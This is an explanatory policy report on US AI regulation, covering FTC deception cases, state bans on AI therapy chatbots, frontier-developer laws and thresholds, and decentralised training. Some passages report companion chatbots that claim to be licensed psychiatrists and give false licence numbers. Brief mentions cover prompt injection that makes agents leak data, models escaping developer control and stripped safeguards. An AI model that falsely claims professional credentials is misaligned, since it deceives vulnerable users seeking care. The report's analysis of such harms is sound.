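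The Cox case depended on what the companies delivered, which regulators can establish from business records without expertise in AI. The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with supplying Cox with misleading sales material, so it can also pursue the firms behind a seller's false claims. It added that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting the recordings without proper consent would have been illegal. A seller that honestly advertises an unlawful product can therefore still be charged, and the advertisement can be used as evidence.

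The FTC has withdrawn one order from the 2024 group, against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a tool that produced customer reviews. The FTC complained that Rytr gave other people the means to deceive, noting that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but nobody accused the company of lying about the tool. The order of December 2024 banned Rytr from offering any service of this kind. The agency set the whole order aside on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

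In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners reasoned that a tool with legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit, is not inherently deceptive. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew of any fraud, or even that anyone had published a false review. The commissioners repeated an argument from the 2024 dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, that under the theory behind the case, the makers of pencils, paper and typewriters would be guilty too. Inside Privacy describes the withdrawal as the first result of a July 2025 White House instruction that the agency review all its past orders for undue burdens on AI innovation.

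The same commissioners cited the DoNotPay order as an example of enforcement they meant to continue. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* calls this a "dual approach", in which the agency still pursues false statements about AI products but has cut back on cases about what the products can do. Cases about false claims have continued after a change of government that ended at least one attempt to restrict a tool. But the Rytr decision means a company is unlikely to face FTC action if it sells a tool that is useful for fraud, describes it accurately and does not know what its customers do with it.

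In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader idea of what counts as a claim. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* explains that the FTC thinks people reasonably expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, partly because companies have implied as much for years. A company that secretly steers the answers towards another goal, such as an ideological one, might therefore be deceiving its customers. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reports that the proposal is not final and that the agency has no test for telling deliberate steering from an honest mistake. Officials can check a written claim about voice data against a company's purchases, but to check an implied claim about accuracy they have to work out why a model gave a particular answer, which is hard because models are opaque.

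Investors, like customers, rely on such claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, has brought cases since 2024 against investment advisers for misdescribing their use of AI, according to Mondaq. So a company may have to answer for what it tells its shareholders even if it sells nothing to the public.

### Forbidden claims

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI to schedule appointments or prepare notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. The state's licensing department (IDFPR) can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, fine violators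 up to $10,000 per violation. The legislature passed the Act unanimously, according to IDFPR (2025).

The Illinois ban covers the service as well as the advertisement. However, the Act exempts self-help and educational material for the general public, as long as it is not presented as therapy. The law firm HeplerBroom advises clients to make sure that any company supplying a self-help AI does not claim to provide therapy or mental health services. A company might therefore keep the same chatbot and call it a "companion" instead of a "therapist". This might not work, because the Act defines therapy by its purpose of diagnosing, treating or improving someone's mental health. A court would have to decide whether a program that consoles the same person every night is self-help material.

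Other states have followed. Nevada adopted restrictions in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Holland & Knight.

California has a narrower rule, in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bans any term, letter or phrase in an AI system's "advertising or functionality" that implies a licensed human professional is giving the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the boards that license doctors, nurses and other health workers can ask a court to stop it. They can also enforce older laws on professional titles against whoever develops or deploys the system.

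False advertising was already illegal in California, as was posing as a doctor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) states that the bill's purpose is to make it "crystal clear" that these laws apply to AI. The California Medical Association and a union that represents health workers sponsored the bill, and the committee knew of no opposition, perhaps because developers can easily comply by avoiding certain phrases. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice without using a professional title does not violate the bill.

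The word "functionality" matters because a chatbot can make claims that nobody at the company wrote. In April 2026 a Pennsylvania state investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, where people talk to characters that users have created. He searched for psychiatry and chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, the chatbot said she was and gave an invalid licence number. Users had by then interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

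The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) argues that the company is practising medicine without a licence and asks a court to stop it. The state relied on its existing medical law, which does not require it to show that anyone was harmed. It also did not need to inspect the model, because the investigator only had to ask it questions.

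### Disclaimers and silence

Character.AI replied that its "robust disclaimers" tell users that the characters are not real people and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice, according to Entrepreneur's *A Chatbot Claimed to Be a Licensed Psychiatrist*. Such disclaimers are weak protection when the product contradicts them. Holland & Knight point out that under many state laws, using a protected title may be enough for a violation, whatever else the company says. The FTC took the position in the Cox case that clicking through compulsory terms is not consent, which suggests similar scepticism about small print.

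A company's terms of service do not reliably control what its chatbots say. A June 2025 complaint to the FTC, led by the Consumer Federation of America, cited a Character.AI bot that called itself a licensed therapist and had exchanged 46 million messages. The company's terms prohibited characters that claimed to give medical advice, according to Thubron in *Character.AI and Meta "therapy" chatbots spark FTC complaint*.

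A disclaimer works much better when the rest of the product is consistent with it. If a company calls its chatbot a general assistant, trains it not to claim medical titles and tells users to see a doctor, it has made no claim for a regulator to act on, however much health advice the chatbot gives. Objections then have to be about what the chatbot does. In September 2026, for example, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

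Rules on claims also do little to restrain someone who isn't selling. A person who posts model weights under a false name and without a description has no customers to mislead and has made no claim that could be false. Rytr's critics would add that accuracy is a low standard. A seller may truthfully advertise a program that finds ways into other people's computers, and a rule against false claims won't stop the sale. Some laws ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they apply to large developers and still allow an honest statement that the risk is high.

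### Whether sellers change their behaviour

A month after Pennsylvania sued, journalists at Spotlight PA, a local news organisation, repeated the state's experiment on other services (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). They listed ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, chose or created doctor characters, and asked for a diagnosis of invented symptoms. When prompted, characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers.

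The lawsuit had evidently not led the whole industry to fix an obvious fault. But the test shows little about deterrence in general, because Pennsylvania had sued only one company, a month is a short time, and nobody had tried the same questions on these five sites before the lawsuit. In some cases the reporter also had to write the description that made the character a doctor.

The number of FTC cases is no better as a measure, because more than a dozen in a year could mean that sellers are ignoring the law or that the agency is looking harder. HeplerBroom's advice to its clients suggests that the quickest response to a ban on claims is to change the wording. That would make users less likely to mistake a chatbot for a therapist, but it wouldn't make the chatbot safer. Researchers could measure the effect of the bans by comparing how chatbots describe themselves to users in Illinois and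 in a state without a ban, before and after the Illinois law took effect, and checking whether the rest of the conversation changed too.

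## The case for regulating the company instead of the model

Rules on advertising claims reach even the smallest sellers, since anyone who wants customers has to advertise. At the other end of the industry, a few very large companies build the frontier models, and some writers want governments to supervise these companies much as they supervise banks. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case. Dean Ball worked on it before he joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. They favour entity-based regulation, in which duties depend on features of the company, such as its revenue or research spending, instead of the features of one model.

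Their sample trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, few enough that a regulator could get to know each one. Auditors also already check the spending in a company's accounts, whereas outsiders rarely check its FLOP count.

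Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI to finance rather than medicine. A drug does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve each drug. A bank keeps running its products after it sells them, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product suddenly dangerous. Regulators therefore examine the bank itself, and demand more of large banks than of small ones. An AI company also keeps running its product, and has to watch for users whose prompts get around the model's safeguards and for web pages with hidden instructions that make an AI agent reveal private data.

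The comparison with banks has limits. A bank supervisor can start from the bank's capital as a share of its assets, which both sides know how to calculate, but nobody has an equivalent measure of an AI company's safety. Supervision by size can also go wrong. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the lighter rules for banks of that size in its own review.

### Dangers that no single model creates

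Some risks at an AI company have little to do with the features of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. A saboteur on the staff could damage the systems that keep other models safe. The company could quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such theft and sabotage. A rule about models above a certain size would not cover any of these failures.

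Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a very capable AI agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Neither may be alarming alone, but the agent could get that information from the weaker model. Or a company might run hundreds of small models in parallel, each far below any compute threshold.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a disclosure with each new model has to specify when an adjusted model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. It would also report big decisions between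 those dates. Officials would still face the harder problem of deciding which capabilities matter.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Ball argues against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to spare those companies, but they would then miss small models, which keep improving. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, and eighteen months later models with 8 billion matched it on key benchmarks.

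To see how far the meaning of a threshold can move in two years, suppose a law sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. By Ansari's figure for frontier training, the largest runs double in size every six months.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
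|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the law (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Compute needed to match the first model | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest training run | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, a developer can match the first model with a ninth of the compute. Under the earlier assumptions about H100s, that means about 3,700 chips for 100 days instead of 33,000, so the law no longer covers the new model. Lawmakers would have to lower the threshold ninefold to keep covering models as capable as the first, but raise it sixteenfold to cover only the largest models. Those thresholds are by then 144 times apart, so no single one can serve both purposes.

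The threefold estimate is an average for language models up to 2023, and progress on general benchmarks may not carry over to a particular dangerous capability, such as helping someone design a pathogen. Still, the direction of the trend is hardly in doubt.

A newer model can also be more capable than an older one without using more training compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 six months later, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less compute to train. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extending the training of a smaller model after its initial run on raw text than it would have from another enormous run on raw text. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because the later stage of training also needs more compute as developers expand it.

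Caputo (2025) explains that while companies improved their models mainly by scaling up training on raw text, officials could roughly predict how capable a model would be from the resources that went into it, and prepare. Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending. The EU and California still count further training towards their thresholds, so a developer cannot avoid them simply by moving compute from training on raw text to later training.

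Neither counts inference, the compute used when a customer runs the finished model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. An operator can therefore get more out of a model whose training compute falls below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who compared the gain from such reasoning to a 100,000-fold increase in efficiency. His number came from a poker program, so it isn't a reliable guide to language models, but the effect is well established. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a smaller version of o1 that beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics.

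Even an honest developer may struggle to calculate its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count the compute used to generate synthetic training text, work repeated after a crash, or experiments that produced no improvement. If a model keeps learning from its users, all of its inference might count as training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that some accounting rules, such as leaving out repeated work and abandoned branches of a run, would let developers hide substantial parts of the process. Stricter rules would close these gaps but give companies and inspectors more to argue about.

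A law could instead apply when a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise against this for now, partly because researchers disagree about how to recognise such abilities, and partly because companies would have a reason not to look for them if finding one brought new duties.

As methods improve, Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would also miss capabilities it once covered. If methods improve ninefold in two years, a company might achieve for about $110 million what once cost $1 billion, which would put it well below the spending line. Spending is easier to measure than FLOP and tracks the leading companies better, but it is no better at tracking a fixed level of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that they set out to regulate the frontier, where the least understood risks appear first.

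### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these facts. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but the best one available before a model exists. They would use it as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, and its developer's obligations would depend on tests of the model itself. The Institute for Law & AI also favors a filter and wants governments to update it regularly.

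This answers the complaint about overreach fairly well, as long as crossing the threshold triggers only a notification and some tests. It does less to prevent the opposite error of missing a dangerous model, because officials never examine models below the threshold. European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its abilities justify it, and change the threshold without a new act of Parliament.

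Elsewhere, updating the rules is difficult. An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power in response to opposition, according to a committee analysis by the California Assembly. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year from January 2027, and the legislature will have to pass them. The number of models above the compute threshold is also growing. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With 200 models above the threshold, officials would still have to choose which ones to focus on.

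The two sides are closer than they seem. Ball calls thresholds a plausible first draft for the limited purpose of getting the four or so leading companies to talk to the government, but he objects when lawmakers attach lasting and expensive duties to them.

### Three state laws

American states have combined the two approaches. California began with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Its legislators cited principles that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

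Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model helps someone make weapons, commits serious crimes without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control.

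Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they look for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and decide whether to release a model. Every three months, the company normally sends the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, though it can propose a different schedule. Unlike most rules on sales, this covers models that the public has never seen, but the public cannot read the summaries.

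New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to a pure compute rule. As signed in December 2025, it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. It also covered cheaper models with similar abilities if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

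The amendment also gave enforcement and rulemaking powers to the Department of Financial Services, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. This agency already supervises New York's banks and insurers, so the comparison between AI developers and banks now extends to who regulates them.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first of these laws to require an independent audit. Large developers must hire an outsider every year to check that they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's emergency management agency may also publish a list of large developers that comply, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The list would be AI's closest equivalent to a public register of licensed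 nuclear sites, though companies would not need permission to operate.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Trigger for the main duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
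| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The laws cover any developer whose models people in these states can use, wherever the company is based. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard. A company would gain little by leaving California, contrary to what Scherer feared.

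*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The company writes its own framework, and the Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows it. The group adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Letting companies set their own standards is the most serious weakness of the state laws; banks, by comparison, cannot choose their own capital requirements. Still, a published framework gives employees, journalists and the attorney general something to hold the company to, and California requires the company to justify any material change within 30 days.

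The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the fines are small for companies of that size. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of $500 million, while the European rules for general-purpose models allow fines of up to 3 per cent of revenue.

All three laws also apply only to companies that train a model above a compute threshold. A company that trained only models just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have no duties under them, however high its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that company, though they call a mixed design a sensible intermediate step.

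### The White House accord

The federal government has asked companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for skills in cyberattacks and in biological or chemical weapons, and stops them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks it. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

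This is close to the middle of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range, which includes auditors and a chief risk officer who reports to the board. It also covers training, so it applies before release. The accord has no threshold because it binds only its signatories.

Trump called the safety accord he signed with six AI companies "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. Each company therefore chooses its own examiner, and the accord sets no penalty for a bad result.

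A broken promise might still have legal consequences, since the FTC has long brought deception cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord but never hired an auditor could face a similar case. One that hired a friendly auditor probably could not, because the accord is too vague to show that the company had broken its promise.

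In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by early February 2027.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws through pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, but it had not done so by early December 2026. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House asked for a single national standard in March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute.

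The most developed federal proposal began as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June version applied to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in revenue. It would have required audits every six months, set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. It would have been much stricter than the state laws it displaced.

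The draft was then split into several bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which covers developers training models above 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, the act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the act would "federalize" the three state frontier laws.

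The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both houses in the November elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. These requirements would apply to how a company does its research, the area Scherer thought would be hardest to regulate.

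Under the new outline, a stricter Illinois audit rule would stand, so companies would still face several sets of rules, which is the industry's main complaint. At a debate on 1 December, the head of a technology trade association asked for one consistent standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who plans to reintroduce his own AI safety bill, objected to the three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The worked example above supports his objection, since the meaning of a fixed threshold would change 27-fold in that time.

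### Spin-offs, small firms and volunteers

A company might try to avoid a revenue or spending test by moving its AI research into a separate firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because courts and bank regulators have long experience of looking through corporate structures, and because there are so few frontier companies that an evasion would be obvious. California includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. The Illinois General Assembly (2026) used the same words in an amendment to its bill. If a company with $2 billion in revenue puts its models in a subsidiary that earns nothing, the subsidiary still counts as a large frontier developer.

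The definition sets no ownership threshold for control. American banking law sets one at 25 per cent of any class of voting shares. Without a threshold, an investor could own a large minority stake in a developer, supply all its chips and argue that the two were unaffiliated.

Independent spin-offs are a bigger gap. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product. If a company like this trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, its lack of revenue would exempt it from the framework and the quarterly summaries. The short public report is due only on release, so a company that did not release its model would have to report little more than serious incidents. The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up whose sales passed $500 million in March 2027 would have no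 extra duties until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids both problems because it is based on spending, including planned spending.

Small firms with dangerous specialised models escape both kinds of trigger. On the earlier assumptions, 100 days of training on about 33 H100s, or just over four servers, could reach the 10²³ FLOP threshold that Biden's order set for biological models. A firm of a dozen people could afford them. California's law would not cover such a firm's model, whatever its size, because it applies only to models with broad training data and general uses. A compute threshold for one field works better against this risk than any test of the company's size.

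California's legislators wrote in the law itself that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state might then need more legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. If only a few firms made such models, a second set of company rules could cover them. If many people could make them, governments might consider restricting who may own or use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such restrictions as a serious threat to personal liberty and doubt they would work without close international cooperation. They put more trust in strengthening hospitals, power grids and other vital services against attack. In biology, the companies that make synthetic DNA may also be a chokepoint, because a pathogen designed on a computer cannot infect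 anyone until it is made.

Firms that adapt someone else's open-weight model mostly escape regulation as well. California counts the compute used in the original training toward a model's total, but a firm is a frontier developer only if it used the required amount of compute itself. A firm that downloads a model above the threshold and spends a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards is therefore not a frontier developer. The original developer may have duties for the weights it published, but it has no control over the altered copy.

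Volunteer training networks have no revenue and may have no company behind them, although the start-ups that currently run such networks are ordinary companies with investors and addresses, which a regulator could contact. California's law applies to any "person" who has started training a frontier model, so it might cover an organiser. But the law also requires that person to have used, or to intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. An organiser could argue that the volunteers did the computing, and each volunteer's share would be far below the threshold.

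## Can a leading model be trained without a large, visible site?

Thresholds for training compute, reports on clusters and satellite surveys are based on the assumption that the developer of a leading model needs one or more large buildings full of chips. If scattered machines could do the same work, training would again be discreet and diffuse in Scherer's sense. The dispute over whether they can is partly about engineering and partly about who owns the machines.

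### One owner or many

Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by how many places hold the chips and how many parties supply them. xAI trained Grok 3 at one site with its own chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites but controlled the whole run, which is distributed training. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on chips from many contributors on different continents. Kryś and colleagues class this run as decentralised.

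INTELLECT-1 was only loosely decentralised. Decentralised training is supposed to have no central coordinator, but Prime Intellect accepted only approved contributors, and the run peaked at 14 servers with 112 H100s in total. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had achieved a fully decentralised run by mid-2025. In practice, "decentralised" usually means that several parties own the machines while one organisation runs the project.

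Large companies turn to distributed training because they need electricity. The biggest training runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which very few places could supply. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. The article also quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its sites.

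Lennart Heim and the compute researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about regulation were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier training run, even one spread across several locations, so governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers could share their customer records so that nobody could split a run among several providers unnoticed. Heim and Pilz also think that each site would still be too big to hide, and that laying fibre between sites would require large construction projects.

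Heim and Pilz's argument is convincing for the companies now at the frontier. If ten sites supply 100 megawatts each instead of one site supplying a gigawatt, satellites can still detect all ten. Even smaller sites would leave traces in electricity meter readings and chip makers' sales records. SpaceXAI would have had less reason to assemble more than 1.2 gigawatts of computing equipment in Memphis if dividing a run among small sites had no drawbacks, though sites like that also serve customers. The argument is weaker against a developer who wants to hide and has the money to avoid the usual suppliers.

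### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually spread training over many chips by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. Each group works out how the parameters should change. The groups then exchange these corrections and all apply the average, so every copy is identical before the next step. A correction contains one number for each parameter, so it is as large as the model.

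Inside a data centre, special cables carry this traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen on a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. The example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, which took about 235,000 steps to train. To send a correction and receive the average once, with 32 bits for each number, takes

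2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days,

so 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, makes these exchanges much rarer. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2023, building on earlier work. Each site starts from the same shared model and trains its own copy on its own text for many steps without contacting anyone. It then reports how far its copy has moved from the shared model, and the sites combine their reports:

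new shared model = old shared model + average of (each site's copy − old shared model)

Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0 at three sites, and after 500 local steps it is 5.3 at the first, 5.1 at the second and 5.5 at the third. The average change is +0.3, so all three sites restart from 5.3, having exchanged data once instead of 500 times. The published method improves on plain averaging by also using some of the direction of earlier updates, a technique called momentum.

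Douillard and colleagues found that running up to 500 local steps between exchanges reduced quality only slightly. Developers can reduce the traffic further by rounding the numbers to a few bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest to add to the next exchange. The organisers of a 2026 run called Covenant-72B used both techniques to shrink each exchange more than 146-fold, and they exchanged data every 30 steps. Together, the smaller and less frequent exchanges cut traffic about 4,400-fold, which would reduce the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to a little over one.

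Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil had told Transformer that training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI concluded in a December 2025 review that slow connections probably wouldn't limit such runs soon, but warned that nobody had tested many of the techniques at scale or together.

### What the method costs

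DiLoCo becomes less efficient as sites are added. Each copy learns from different text and moves in a slightly different direction, and the average of many directions wastes part of the work. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that loss recurs with every further eightfold increase, 10,000 sites would need

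1.5 ^ (log 10,000 ÷ log 8) = 1.5 ^ 4.4 ≈ 6 times

as much compute as one data centre to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and a developer could compensate with more chips or more time. The loss also affects compute thresholds. On these figures, a 10,000-site run that reached the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would yield a model about as good as a single data centre could train with 1.7 × 10²⁴, so a threshold in FLOP would overstate how capable the scattered developer's model was.

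Memory is another limit. In plain DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model, so laptops and gaming computers can't be used to train large models. Pluralis Research, another start-up, splits the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Those results are also large, so Pluralis compresses them about a hundredfold.

Google is still developing DiLoCo, mainly to cope with chip failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, assumes that each chip fails about once a year, so a run with 2.4 million chips would have a failure every 13 seconds. If all the chips work in step, each failure interrupts them all, and in the team's simulation the chips spent only 40 per cent of their time on useful work. That rose to 86 per cent when the team divided the chips into 16 groups that train separately and synchronise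 in the background. The real experiments used only around a thousand chips. In this design a central program collects and merges the groups' updates, so whoever runs it controls the training run.

Later stages of training need less communication between machines. In reinforcement learning, many machines attempt problems and a smaller group uses the scored attempts to update the model. Slow connections matter less because the machines can work for a while with a slightly outdated model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributed machines to generate attempts, which it used to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse on some tests than the model it started from, though nobody knows whether decentralisation caused this. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional centralised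 setting. But reinforcement learning is a growing part of frontier development, and Transformer reports that it could remove the need for the large buildings and fibre projects that make training easy to monitor.

### The gap and the growth rate

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. These runs trained the 40-billion-parameter Consilience from Nous Research, an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis, and INTELLECT-1. The largest frontier runs, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about a thousand times as much. The start-ups had hoped to be much further along. According to Kryś and colleagues, Prime Intellect had aimed earlier in 2025 to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of the year.

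However, internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, which Epoch AI gives as about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates held, internet runs would gain on the frontier by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, so

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(4).

A 1,000-fold gap would take 5.0 years to close. Epoch AI estimates 5.5 years, which implies a gap of about 2,000-fold. That is consistent with its range, since the smaller internet training runs were much more than 1,000 times below the frontier. Either way, internet runs would catch up around 2031.

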